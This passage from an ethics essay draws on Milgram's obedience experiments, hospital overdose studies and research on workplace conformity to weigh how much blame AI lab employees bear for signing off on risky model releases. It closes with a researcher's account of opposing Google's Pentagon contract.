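The results of the baseline experiment don't fit the idea that every new chance to refuse is worth as much as the last. If it were, people who kept getting chances would sooner or later take one. The table shows how many men stopped after each shock and what share they were of those still taking part.

| Last shock given | Men still taking part | Men who stopped | Share who stopped |
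|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 285 volts | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 300 volts | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 315 volts | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| 330 volts | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 345 volts | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 360 volts | 28 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 375 volts | 27 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 390 to 435 volts | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 40 men, 26 reached the last switch. If an eighth of the men still taking part had stopped at each of the ten chances to refuse from 300 volts onward, only ten or eleven would have reached it.

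The fall could be due to selection. Suppose 20 of the 40 men had a one-in-four probability of stopping at each chance to refuse, while the other 20 would never stop. On average, five of the 40 men, or 12.5 percent, would stop at the first chance. By the sixth, most of the waverers would have left, and on average only about 5 percent of the remaining men would stop, even though no man's probability of stopping had changed.

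It could equally be due to growing commitment. Suppose that all 40 men were alike and each began with a 12.5 percent chance of stopping, but that every further shock cut this chance by a fifth, because stopping would mean admitting that the previous shock had been wrong too. At the sixth opportunity to stop, the chance would be about 4 percent. Fourteen refusals are too few to tell these two patterns apart.

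The two explanations have different consequences for blame. If selection explains the fall, a man who reached 450 volts may have found the last switch no harder to refuse than the first. If commitment explains it, refusing became harder as he went on. That somewhat reduces his blame for the later shocks, but it puts more weight on the earlier ones, when stopping was still fairly easy.

The figures also fit two simpler explanations. The first is that nothing new happened after 315 volts to make anyone reconsider. Nine of the 14 men stopped after 300 or 315 volts, the only two switches at which the learner pounded on the wall, and after that he was silent. The second is that the men could see they were approaching the end of the row. Navarick, who thinks people stop mainly to escape their own distress, points out that finishing also brings relief, and that it gets closer with every step. A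 man with three switches left can finish in a couple of minutes without defying anybody.

Later evidence supports the idea that people refuse when something prompts them. Burger and Navarick both cite Packer's analysis of eight of Milgram's conditions, in which full obedience ranged from 30 to 65 percent. The lower rates came almost entirely from more people stopping at 150 volts, where the learner first demanded to be let out. His later pleas had little effect. In the basic version with a protesting learner, 79 percent of the participants who went past 150 volts continued to the maximum shock.

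Refusals in Utrecht also began when the victim first asked for the remarks to stop. Navarick's percentages for the version without the experimenter fit a group of 22, of whom five stopped after the eighth remark, four after the ninth, three after the tenth, none after the eleventh and two after the twelfth. On these numbers, about 23 percent of the remaining participants stopped at each of the first three requests, a steadier rate than Milgram's, but the eight who continued past the twelfth remark all finished.

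The same pattern appears in a much darker case, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot at least 1,500 Jewish civilians at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. Navarick draws on the historian Christopher Browning's account. The commander offered the older men a way out beforehand, and 10 to 12 of almost 500 took it. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men in the firing squads quit at some point that day, most of them very early. The killings went on until November 1943, and Navarick reports no withdrawals after Józefów. One policeman said after the war that at the time "we didn't reflect about it at all". Nothing that critics accuse AI researchers of resembles this crime, but the case undermines the assumption that people given months to reconsider will do so. However, the commanders took steps to make refusal less likely at the next massacre, so the passing of time can't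 be the whole explanation for the lack of withdrawals.

Some people refuse only after many earlier chances to do so. Navarick describes a virtual-reality version by Slater and colleagues in which 24 participants could see and hear a computer-generated learner and give her up to 20 shocks. Only one participant quit when the learner first demanded to leave, but five quit between the 16th and 19th shocks. Navarick suggests that their stress had built up more slowly. If he is right, a long job could make refusal less likely as well as more likely, because an employee who recovers every evening may never reach the level of distress at which these participants stopped.

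### Sixteen quarterly reviews

In an invented example, a lab asks an employee's team every quarter to sign off on the safety tests for its latest model. Over four years she signs all 16 reviews, and signing is wrong each time. A critic says she had 16 chances to refuse and took none. How much this adds to the case against her depends on how the 16 choices were related.

If an employee has a 10 percent chance of refusing at each of 16 reviews, and each choice is independent of the others, the chance that she never refuses is 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. About four out of five people like her would have refused at least once, so her record is fairly unusual.

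Suppose instead that half the staff have a 20 percent chance of refusing at each review and the other half have none. The average chance of refusal at the first review is still 10 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen employee never refuses rises to 51 percent. By the end, nearly everyone who could have refused has done so, and about 97 percent of those who signed every time belong to the half that was never going to refuse. We can therefore infer a good deal about what kind of employee she is from her four-year record, but most of that record was settled before the first review.

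Finally, suppose that anyone who signs at the first review signs at every later one. Then 90 percent never refuse, and the other 15 reviews add nothing to her chance of refusing.

So if 10 percent refuse at the first review, 19, 51 or 90 percent may never refuse, depending on the pattern. The critic's count of 16 is most impressive if choices are independent, but the baseline experiment gives us little reason to favour that assumption. Real choices are probably a mixture of all three patterns.

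Like the obedience rate, these percentages can't distinguish people who were unable to refuse from those who were merely unwilling. The percentage is the same whether an employee was never going to refuse because she liked the salary, which is no excuse, or because she had lost the ability to see anything wrong, which is a much better excuse.

### What extra time does to the excuse

Having more time weakens the excuse of haste more than any other. A participant who had to read a question, check the answer, announce the voltage and press a switch every 45 seconds can plausibly claim that he had no chance to step back and judge what he was doing. An employee can plausibly say the same about a rushed decision the night before a release, but not about four years of such decisions.

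She might say instead, as Milgram said of many participants, that she knew she should stop but couldn't bring herself to do it. Extra time weakens this claim too, though less. Someone who can't say no to her manager's face can write to him in the evening, or decide on Sunday what she will say on Monday, whereas Prozi had no time away from the experimenter. But someone who has planned to refuse several times and backed down at every meeting has better evidence of a real difficulty than Prozi could have had after half an hour.

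Repeated chances to refuse also give an employee more opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, if she can use them. A review matters a lot if she sees the test results, has a few days to read them and can withhold her signature, but little if she gets a one-page summary five minutes before the meeting. Looking closely at one or two reviews is therefore a better way to judge her blame than counting them. Time affects duress only if she can use it to make leaving affordable, because time alone doesn't make a threat less serious.

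The Utrecht participants who received a warning obeyed as often as those who received none, but they could no longer plead ignorance by saying that the orders had taken them by surprise. Extra time can remove an excuse without making refusal more common. Having time to think can therefore make lab employees more blameworthy, even if most people given that time still obey.

A better argument from defenders is that many employees have thought about the risks for years and stayed because they concluded that the work was worth doing, or that the models would be more dangerous without them. Signing 16 times after careful thought doesn't show the disregard for other people that signing 16 times without reading would. Defenders who argue this are claiming that staying was justified. If it wasn't, the employee made an error of judgment that she had every opportunity to correct, and she can't blame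 an experimenter for hurrying her. But her years of thinking may still count in her favour, since they show that she took the danger seriously.

If early compliance made later refusal harder, tracing moves much of the blame back to the first review. But a new employee usually knows least at that point, and she isn't to blame for signing if she had no reason to doubt the tests. In that case, the critic has to find a later review at which the employee had reason to look again, such as the one after a failed test or a colleague's resignation.

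## What deceived novices and informed professionals know

An employee who approves a model after it has failed a safety test may say that nobody told her about the failure. Milgram's participants can make a stronger claim, because the experimenter lied to them repeatedly. Whether employees lose this part of the excuse depends on how far the lies excuse the participants and how much people inside a lab know.

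### What the experimenter lied about

The experimenter himself was a fake. Milgram had hired a 31-year-old high-school biology teacher to play him. Professional engravers had made the front panel of the shock generator, which named a manufacturer in Waltham, Massachusetts, and every switch set off a red light, a buzz and the clicking of relays. The main falsehoods affected the participants' excuse in different ways:

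| What the experimenter led participants to believe | What it did for their excuse |
|---|---|
| The study would show how punishment affects learning, which scientists knew very little about | Gave the shocks an apparently useful purpose |
| The learner was a volunteer who got his role by chance | Made the arrangement look fair, and made it look as if he had agreed to it |
| The shocks could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage | Reduced blame for risking a lasting injury, but not for causing pain |
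| The participant had no choice but to go on | Helped only those who believed it |
| The shocks were real | Made things worse, because participants thought they were hurting someone |

The participants' strongest excuse was the experimenter's assurance that the shocks would cause no permanent tissue damage. He was required by his script to repeat it whenever a participant asked about permanent injury, so a man who responsibly checked got the same answer again and had nobody else to ask.

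The participant did have one small hint. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes a form that participants signed just before they started, releasing Yale from any legal claims. The experimenter was instructed to present it with the payment receipt and remark that the project was "not dangerous". A careful reader might have wondered why a harmless memory study needed such a form, but that is a lot to expect of someone who is being paid and given instructions.

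If a participant said that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter replied that the participant had to go on "whether the learner likes it or not". Participants cannot use this reply to plead ignorance, because it contained no information about the shocks. It was a moral claim, which they could judge as well as the experimenter could.

The lie that the shocks were real doesn't excuse the participants either. No one got hurt, but a man who shoots at his neighbour can't excuse himself by saying that somebody had secretly loaded the gun with blanks.

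### Trusting a scientist at Yale

Participants were arguably right to trust the experimenter even after the pounding began. The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants would have sensed, if only vaguely, that Yale would never expose a volunteer to serious danger. Russell quotes an obedient participant who reasoned that the researchers would not get themselves into trouble by doing somebody serious physical damage. In *Irrational Exuberance*, the economist Robert Shiller similarly argued that people have learned that when experts tell them something is all right, it usually is. In this case the experts were correct, since the man in the next room was not being shocked.

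This argument rests on more than the experimenter's grey coat, because a university has a reputation to lose, and that is real evidence about how it will treat people. But other evidence can outweigh it, and a participant can have reason to stop pressing switches while he still mostly trusts the experimenter. Suppose he begins 99 percent sure that the learner is in no serious danger, and that pounding followed by silence is 20 times as likely if the learner is in danger as if he isn't. After hearing the pounding stop, he should be about 83 percent sure that the learner is safe, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that he is giving shocks to a man in serious danger for the sake of a memory test.

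Recordings of the sessions also raise doubts about whether trust in science kept participants going. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on a study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who listened to 136 sessions. No obedient participant followed the whole procedure for every shock. On average, they skipped or spoiled at least one step 48.4 percent of the time, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, so that he could not have heard it. Participants who eventually refused had skipped or spoiled a step only 30.6 percent of the time before they stopped.

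A man who continues because he believes in the experiment has every reason to follow the procedure properly. But stress makes people sloppy, and the tapes don't reveal motives. The experimenter also seldom corrected the mistakes, so participants may have concluded that the mistakes didn't matter.

### Whether participants believed in the shocks

All of this assumes that participants believed what they heard. Milgram wrote in 1963 that they did, with few exceptions. Gina Perry, a historian of science, found an unpublished analysis in his archive that suggests otherwise. In it, Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared how far participants went with how firmly they believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 18 of 23 variations, full believers gave lower shocks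 on average than other participants. If belief made no difference, chance would produce 18 or more such results only about once in 190 times.

Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, adds that the data came from 656 questionnaires. Dolan also reports that 56 percent of these participants refused at some point, and that those who believed the shocks were real were about two and a half times as likely to refuse. Perry had earlier estimated that only half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, and that 66 percent of this half disobeyed.

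If these figures describe the same people, about 46 percent of the other half must have refused for the overall rate to be 56 percent. The "two and a half times" therefore probably compares odds, not percentages. It also follows that only 17 percent of participants both fully believed in the shocks and gave all of them. However, the 56 percent figure combines very different versions of the experiment, including some in which Milgram deliberately weakened the experimenter's authority, so it doesn't contradict the baseline experiment, in which 26 out of 40 participants obeyed.

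*True believers* (Doris, Niemi and Machery, 2024) rejects the idea that participants generally saw through the deception. The same researchers write in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American) that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so upset by shocks they knew to be fake, and point to 20 replications around the world, some of which involved no shocks.

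Part of this disagreement is about how to classify participants who believed the shocks were real but had reservations. Milgram answered the sceptics that 80.1 percent of participants had thought the shocks "fully" or "probably" real. If about half believed fully, some 30 percent believed with reservations. Milgram counted these people as believers, while Perry grouped them with the doubters in her comparison.

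Participants may also have misremembered what they believed. According to Scientific American, Milgram told them the truth before asking, and a man who had given every shock had a motive to remember being suspicious. Faulty memory can't fully explain what participants said in a separate set of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Dolan reports that most obedient participants in that set said they had continued because the learner was not really being harmed. But they could have said this either because they suspected a hoax or because they believed the shocks were real and accepted the assurance that they did no damage, so it doesn't show that they saw through the experiment.

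Either side of the dispute makes it harder to extend the excuse to employees. If Perry is right, many obedient participants have a good excuse, because they thought nobody was being harmed. But an employee who thinks her company's models are dangerous doesn't have that excuse. The experiment would also be much weaker evidence for the argument's first premise, that ordinary people obey orders to do something they believe is seriously wrong. If Doris and colleagues are right, the experiment remains good evidence about authority, but the participants lose most of their excuse of ignorance.

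Russell and Robert Gregory take a position between the two. They argue that it doesn't matter whether participants were convinced, because the wall between the rooms meant that none of them could be certain the shocks were fake. Anyone who was unsure and went on was risking another man's safety. Russell describes a participant in a version where the learner was somebody he knew. When the man said he didn't believe the shocks were real, the experimenter replied that in that case he might as well continue. The man refused, saying "I can't take that chance."

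I think this is right about what participants should have done, but someone who doubted he was hurting a man still deserves less blame than someone who was sure of it.

 

The doubting participant is also the one most like a typical lab employee, because the employee is rarely certain that her work will do harm, and experts disagree widely about how likely harm is.

### Two orders for an overdose

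Milgram's participants were novices, and Burger thought the novelty of the situation made it harder for them to refuse. Two hospital studies tested trained people in a familiar situation.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on their wards, calling himself Dr Smith, a name none of them knew. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten and promised to sign the paperwork when he arrived. The label on the bottle gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules forbade nurses to take telephone orders from doctors they didn't know, and Astroten was not on the list of approved drugs. (The researchers had invented it, and the pills were harmless.) Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the drug when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing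 students, 31 said they would refuse.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They let a stranger's apparent expertise outweigh the evidence on the label. The rest never noticed, but their ignorance is hard to excuse because reading the label is part of a nurse's job.

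The nurses and the lab employees both have one point in their favour that Milgram's participants lacked. Gizmodo points out that the nurses had reason to think withholding the drug could do as much damage as giving it. Stopping the shocks was obviously safe for the learner, whereas a patient may need his medicine. Defenders of lab employees often make a similar argument, that refusing to build a model has its own dangers.

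Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 with some changes, and only 2 of 18 nurses (11 percent) were ready to give the overdose. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)* gives the same count and identifies the drug as Valium, which the nurses knew well. The nurses could also talk to colleagues, and the caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital.

It is tempting to conclude that knowledge made the nurses refuse, but the two studies differ in too many ways. Leaving the doctor's name aside, a proper test would need four groups, and the studies supply only two:

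| | Nurse had to decide alone | Nurse could consult colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar drug | 21 of 22 ready to give it | Not tested |
| Familiar drug | Not tested | 2 of 18 ready to give it |

Nurses who knew the drug but were alone would also have refused if knowledge fully explained the refusals, but would have complied almost as often as Hofling's nurses if consultation did. The two could also depend on each other, because a nurse who knows what an overdose of Valium does has something definite to tell a colleague. The results fit all three explanations. The use of a real doctor's name is less of a problem, since it should have made nurses more willing to comply.

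Commentators explain the nurses' defiance in different ways. Simply Psychology reports the view that the nurses' knowledge let them justify it by citing the harm to the patient, while JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss the decision. JoVE also mentions a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who defied doctors had a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who complied.

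Hofling's own results suggest that some kinds of knowledge aren't enough to make people refuse. Around ten of his nurses knew that the dose was over the limit and were still ready to give it. But they knew only a number on a label, whereas the nurses who recognised Valium also knew what too much of it does to a patient. An employee can likewise know that a model has exceeded a threshold in her company's safety policy without having much idea of what could follow. She may not find it much easier to refuse than someone who didn't know, although her knowledge makes her harder to excuse.

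### A lawyer who knew the statement was false

The legal philosopher David Luban applied Milgram's findings to a case in which ignorance played hardly any part. In the 1970s Berkey Photo, a film-processing company, sued Eastman Kodak for abusing its market dominance. Mahlon Perkins, a partner at the law firm defending Kodak, stated under oath that he had destroyed certain documents that he had in fact kept. Joseph Fortenberry, a junior lawyer working with him, knew that the statement was false and stayed silent. Perkins later confessed and went to prison for contempt of court. In *The Ethics of Wrongful Obedience*, Luban quotes a colleague who explained that Fortenberry kept thinking there must be a reason for what Perkins had done.

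Fortenberry knew the facts about the documents, and no lawyer needs an expert to tell him that lying under oath is wrong. He dealt with what he knew by supposing there was a reason, unknown to him, that made the lie innocent. A clever and loyal subordinate can nearly always think of such a possibility. It is a weak excuse, because he could have asked Perkins privately what the reason was.

An employee at a frontier lab does much the same if she has seen a model fail a test, hears her manager tell the executives that it passed, and assumes without asking that he has newer results.

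Subordinates can defer in this way even when their own lives depend on speaking up. *The Social Engineering Solution to Preventing the Murder in the Milgram Experiment* (Tarnow, 2008) describes the crash of a Northwest Airlink flight in December 1993. The intimidating captain made several errors that his inexperienced first officer could see. As they came in too high, the first officer asked whether the captain was going to stay up there as long as he could. The captain said yes, and the voice recorder picked up no further challenge before the plane hit the trees.

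Medicine offers less dramatic examples. In *Learning curves, taking instructions, and patient safety*, a study of prescribing errors, a trainee doctor told interviewers that when a senior colleague names a drug, "as the junior you do what you're told". *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of research, found that the perceived power of doctors discouraged nurses and pharmacists from reporting doctors' mistakes. Training evidently doesn't free people from deference. These cases show how common deference is among professionals, but, as with the obedience rate, that alone doesn't excuse any of them.

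### What lab staff know in 2026

Milgram's experimenter denied that the shocks posed any lasting danger. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody who has joined one of these companies since then can reasonably claim that its leaders hid the general danger.

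The companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would call for stricter safeguards, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how it performed in tests and what went wrong. Anyone can read these documents, so a journalist who follows the field may know more about a model's faults than a recruiter at the company.

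This openness can also reassure employees. Someone who reads a hundred pages about possible dangers may conclude that capable colleagues are managing them. She could be right, but a description of a risk isn't evidence that anyone has reduced it, and the company that writes the system card also wants to release the model.

Much else stays within teams, sometimes including raw test results, arguments over how to interpret them, incident records, security weaknesses, and the reasons for release decisions. Labs have good reason for some of this secrecy, since a leaked method for getting around a model's safeguards would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. As a result, an engineer who keeps the computers running may have no access to the safety tests of the model she is helping to train.

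Confidentiality also cuts employees off from people who could correct them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies held substantial information about risks that they did not share with the public, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns. An employee under such an agreement can't ask an outside expert about a worrying result. If a colleague resigns over something he isn't allowed to discuss, the employee may not learn why he left.

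But she knows that the secrecy exists. If she would never hear bad news about another team's model, hearing none is poor evidence that all is well. Milgram's participants had no comparable warning that anyone was keeping things from them.

### Not knowing, not understanding and not looking

Three people at the same lab might help release a model that had failed a test of whether criminals could misuse it, and each might plead ignorance.

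A recruiter who hires staff for the launch and never hears about the test is ignorant of a fact. Unless something should have made her suspicious, she isn't to blame for not knowing it, and her excuse is about as good as that of a participant who didn't know a shock could cause lasting injury.

A product engineer knows about the result but misses its moral significance, regarding it as an ordinary defect to fix in the next version. Even if an honest moral mistake can excuse someone, he has a weaker claim to that excuse than Milgram's participants. If his company's own safety framework calls for stricter safeguards after such a result, somebody has already explained to him why it matters.

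A manager hears that the test went badly and asks the testers to hold the report until after the launch, so that he can truthfully say he hadn't read it. This is avoided knowledge, the worst of these excuses. He lacks the details only because he suspected what they were. Criminal courts often treat such deliberate blindness much like knowledge, and it seems fair to do the same when assigning blame.

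Real cases are often less clear than the manager's. *Nurses and subordination* reports interviews with 15 former mental nurses, aged 63 to 98, about aversion therapy, a treatment meant to rid patients of what doctors then called sexual deviations. One said, "I didn't ask why – I just did it", and explained that the reasons were the doctor's business. He had learned that asking was not part of his job, as an engineer might learn that safety is the safety team's job, and he doesn't seem to have been protecting himself from an answer. He is less calculating than the manager, but a patient's suffering or a colleague's warning can still give someone like him a reason to ask.

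One argument would excuse nearly all of these people except the manager, but it would also excuse a driver who causes a collision because he never thinks of checking his mirror. Its premise is that we can blame someone for not knowing something only if she was to blame for not finding out, and that she was to blame for that only if she knew she ought to find out. If she didn't know that either, we have to look for an earlier fault, and so on until we reach a moment when she knowingly did wrong. Most people never had such a moment. The driver didn't either, but we blame him because he could have checked and it was reasonable to expect him to.

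Confidentiality affects what we can reasonably expect of lab staff. An engineer who has no access to a test report hasn't avoided reading it. But she can still ask the head of testing whether the model passed, and even a refusal to answer would give her some information.

### Whether expertise raises the standard

Critics of lab employees argue that experts should meet a higher standard. If a child is drowning, we expect more of a strong swimmer than of somebody who can't swim. Professions often turn this into a formal duty. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* notes that nurses are professionally and legally responsible for carrying out medication orders correctly, even though doctors write them. AI engineers have no licence to lose and no equivalent professional code that binds them all, but the swimmer's duty doesn't depend on a licence either.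 An engineer who can see that a safety test is badly designed has a reason to object that a layman would lack.

Defenders reply that expertise also gives employees better grounds for trust, because a researcher can judge the quality of her colleagues' past work. A specialist in computer chips also knows little more about viruses than the recruiter does, so she has to rely on the biologists who test whether a model could help someone spread one.

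Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of her work. Her expertise holds her to a higher standard in her own field, where she can check things for herself. Outside it, she may rely on others, provided that her trust has been tested. If she has seen the safety team approve 20 models, three of them only after faults were fixed, its approval of the next one is some evidence that the model is safe. If she has never heard the team object to any of the 20, she can't tell whether the models were safe or the team approves everything.

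The same employee can therefore have a good excuse for one mistake and a bad one for another. A security engineer who believes the biologists when they wrongly tell her that a model is harmless has not been careless. But if she helps release the same model knowing that thieves could easily steal it, she can't excuse herself by saying that her manager seemed confident, because she is the expert on that question and he should have been listening to her.

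## Deciding alone and deciding among colleagues

The participant in the baseline experiment had no peers to consult, because no one else was doing the same job. Burger points out that people in an unfamiliar situation usually look at what others are doing, and this man could look only at the experimenter. An engineer at a frontier lab can ask her colleagues, which may leave her with less of an excuse, depending on what they say and do.

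### When fellow teachers refused

Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, compared three groups of 40 men. In one group, each man worked alone, as in the baseline experiment, except that the learner protested aloud and demanded to be let out. Twenty-six of the 40 obeyed to the end, by coincidence the same number as in the baseline.

In another group, the participant sat at the shock generator with two more teachers, both actors. One read out the questions, the other said whether the answers were right, and the participant pressed the switches. After 150 volts, when the learner first protested strongly, the actor reading the questions refused to go on and sat down elsewhere in the room. After 210 volts the other actor left his chair too, saying he was "not willing to shock that man against his will". The experimenter told the participant to carry on alone, but only four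 of the 40 participants continued to the end. No other variation weakened the experimenter's authority as much.

The table, worked out from Milgram's figures, shows how many of the men still taking part stopped at each stage.

| Last shock given | Men working alone | Men with two refusing teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 135 volts (nobody else has refused) | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| 150 to 195 volts (one teacher has refused) | 7 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
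| 210 volts (the other teacher refuses) | 0 of 32 | 12 of 27 |
| 225 to 435 volts (both have refused) | 6 of 32 | 11 of 15 |

One refusal seems to have had a modest effect, and with groups this small the difference between 12 and 7 could well be due to chance. The other teacher's refusal made a much bigger difference. We can't tell whether this was because two refusals are more convincing than one or because the participant was now alone at the machine.

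Of the 36 men who stopped, 27 said they would have stopped without the other teachers' influence, and only four definitely credited the others. But when men worked alone, only 14 of 40 stopped, so about half of the 27 were probably wrong.

Milgram gave several reasons why the two refusals worked. The participant got the idea of refusing from them, and saw that refusing was normal and that nothing bad happened to people who did it. The two teachers also stayed in the room, so he had to give any further shocks in front of people who disapproved. One man said he quit because he did not want to seem "callous and cruel" to them. A lab employee may have less of this kind of company, because a colleague who resigns in protest is gone the next time the employee has to decide.

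Colleagues who obeyed had much less effect. In the remaining group, the two actors did as they were told, and when a participant tried to quit, they told him he couldn't. Twenty-nine of the 40 participants obeyed to the end, not significantly more than the 26 who did so without fellow teachers. Milgram suggested that the men who might have given in to their fellow teachers had already given in to the experimenter.

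In one version, a colleague took over the switch and the participant only read out the word test. Of the 40 participants, 37 stayed to the end, which the Dublin Review of Books confirms was the highest obedience in the whole series. Dividing up the work seems to have kept people going better than a colleague's encouragement did.

### Why one quiet refusal changed little

In one version of Burger's replication, the participant first watched another supposed participant stop after 90 volts, and obedience didn't fall significantly. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, lists differences that make it unsafe to compare this result directly with Milgram's, which it seems to contradict. Burger used one refuser instead of two, the refusal was less dramatic, and it came before the participant had done anything. Miller also suspects that participants were not yet torn between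 the experimenter and the learner, so they weren't looking for a way out.

Burger also ended every session at 150 volts, for ethical reasons, and measured only whether participants were willing to go further. By that measure, Milgram's refusing teachers would have seemed to have no effect either, since 36 of the 40 men who sat with them went past 150 volts, compared with 33 of the 40 who worked alone. The effect appeared later, after the learner had protested and both refusing teachers had left their chairs.

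So the two results are compatible. They suggest that an objection has more influence when it is firm, when someone else backs it, and when the listener already has doubts. A colleague who mentions over lunch that he would rather not work on a project is more like Burger's refuser. If an employee ignores him, that isn't good evidence that she would have ignored two colleagues who refused to sign off on a failed test.

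### Following orders and following colleagues

*Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace* (Hamilton and Sanders, 1995) sets out four ways in which Milgram distinguished obedience from conformity. People obey somebody above them but conform to their equals. Conforming means copying what others do, which obeying need not involve. An order is explicit, while pressure to conform usually goes unspoken. Afterwards, people who obeyed readily say that they were following orders, but those who conformed deny it, because they heard no command and so regard what they did as their own choice.

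Much of the pressure on lab employees probably comes from colleagues. If a manager orders an engineer to ignore a failed test, she can cite the order later. But perhaps more often, eight people in a meeting nod at a release plan and she nods too. She can't say anybody ordered her to, and she is unlikely to say she copied the others. She'll probably say she agreed with the plan, and she may well believe it, just as many of Milgram's participants believed they would have stopped even if their peers hadn't.

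This changes the excuse she can give. Fred Prozi could say that he had argued with the experimenter and lost, but an engineer who never noticed any pressure can't claim that it was too hard to resist. She can say that eight calm experts made the plan look safe. That is a plea of ignorance, and how far it excuses her depends on how good her reasons were for trusting them.

Hamilton and Sanders asked about 600 people in each of three capital cities to judge such cases. In one story, a car company's design engineer fails to test adequately because time is short, and a defect later injures several people. Some respondents heard that he had decided by himself, others that he had gone along with his colleagues or followed his boss. In other versions he headed the design team. Respondents rated his responsibility from 0 to 100.

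| City and role | Decided by himself | Went along with colleagues | Followed his boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, engineer | 70 | 53 | 45 |
| Washington, head of team | 70 | 70 | 59 |
| Moscow, engineer | 77 | 53 | 45 |
| Moscow, head of team | 82 | 70 | 68 |
| Tokyo, engineer | 74 | 54 | 37 |
| Tokyo, head of team | 75 | 68 | 58 |

Respondents in all three cities gave the engineer some allowance for going along with colleagues and more for following his boss. They gave the head of the team less, although that may be partly because senior people in these stories received general policies rather than specific orders. In another story, about a journalist who suppresses a report on pollution, it made little difference whether he had acted alone. Hamilton and Sanders suggest that people expect a professional in that position to use his own judgment. They may expect the same of a safety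 researcher at a lab.

These are opinions about blame, and the public can be wrong, but the law draws much the same distinction. Hamilton and Sanders write, "To obey can be a duty; to conform never is." An employee has promised to do what her manager reasonably asks, but not to agree with her colleagues.

### What silence does to the others

Miller points out that a subordinate who keeps quiet while a group makes an immoral decision may be obeying as destructively as one who presses a switch. Suppose that all eight people in the release meeting privately doubt the safety tests. Each sees seven people who seem untroubled and concludes that the doubts must be unfounded. Nobody has lied, but by seeming untroubled each has helped to mislead the other seven.

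An employee who signs without comment makes it a little harder for the next person to object. Milgram's lone participants didn't have this effect on anybody, because each man never heard what the previous one had done. Having colleagues therefore gives an employee a reason to stay silent and also increases the harm her silence can do.

Having colleagues also makes it easier to leave objecting to somebody else. If three flatmates smell gas and each assumes that another has phoned the gas company, none of them has much of an excuse, because any of them could have asked. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a colleague has reported a failed test to the people who can stop the release has a fairly good reason not to report it again, but merely assuming that somebody has reported it is a poor reason.

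Colleagues can correct mistakes as well as spread them, which may be why the nurses who could consult one another mostly refused to give an overdose. Miller notes that nobody has tested what Milgram's participants would have done if they could have discussed the task with others first.

### Alexander Turner at Google DeepMind

Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, looked for allies in 2026 and later published an account of what happened. His campaign began in January, when he learned that Google sold cloud services to the US department whose officers had just killed two people. It soon widened to include military contracts. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Turner feared that Google would accept the Pentagon's terms.

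In late February he wrote in an internal discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He noted who they were and contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a deal without such limits.

Turner then asked senior people to do more, and he says nearly all of them declined. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but, according to Turner, didn't take up a proposal to head a review body for military contracts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, referred Turner's 25-page plan to two senior policy staff, and Turner says he never heard what they thought of it. Other senior managers told him not to worry, saying that the company's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign.

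At the end of April, after more than 600 employees had asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified work, news outlets reported that the company had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that nobody should use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Turner resigned over the deal, and he knows of only one other person who did.

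This is Turner's side of the story. He leaves out what people told him in private and acknowledges that readers can't check how he characterises them. He infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean may have pushed hard and lost. The New York Times separately reported on the petition, and reported that some Pentagon officials were wary of Google because its employees had protested before and had signed the brief.

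Google's leaders also have a defence. Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risks. Bloomberg reported that Google had dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, although the company's official reason was a lack of resources. If the report is right, objections inside the company sometimes change its decisions.

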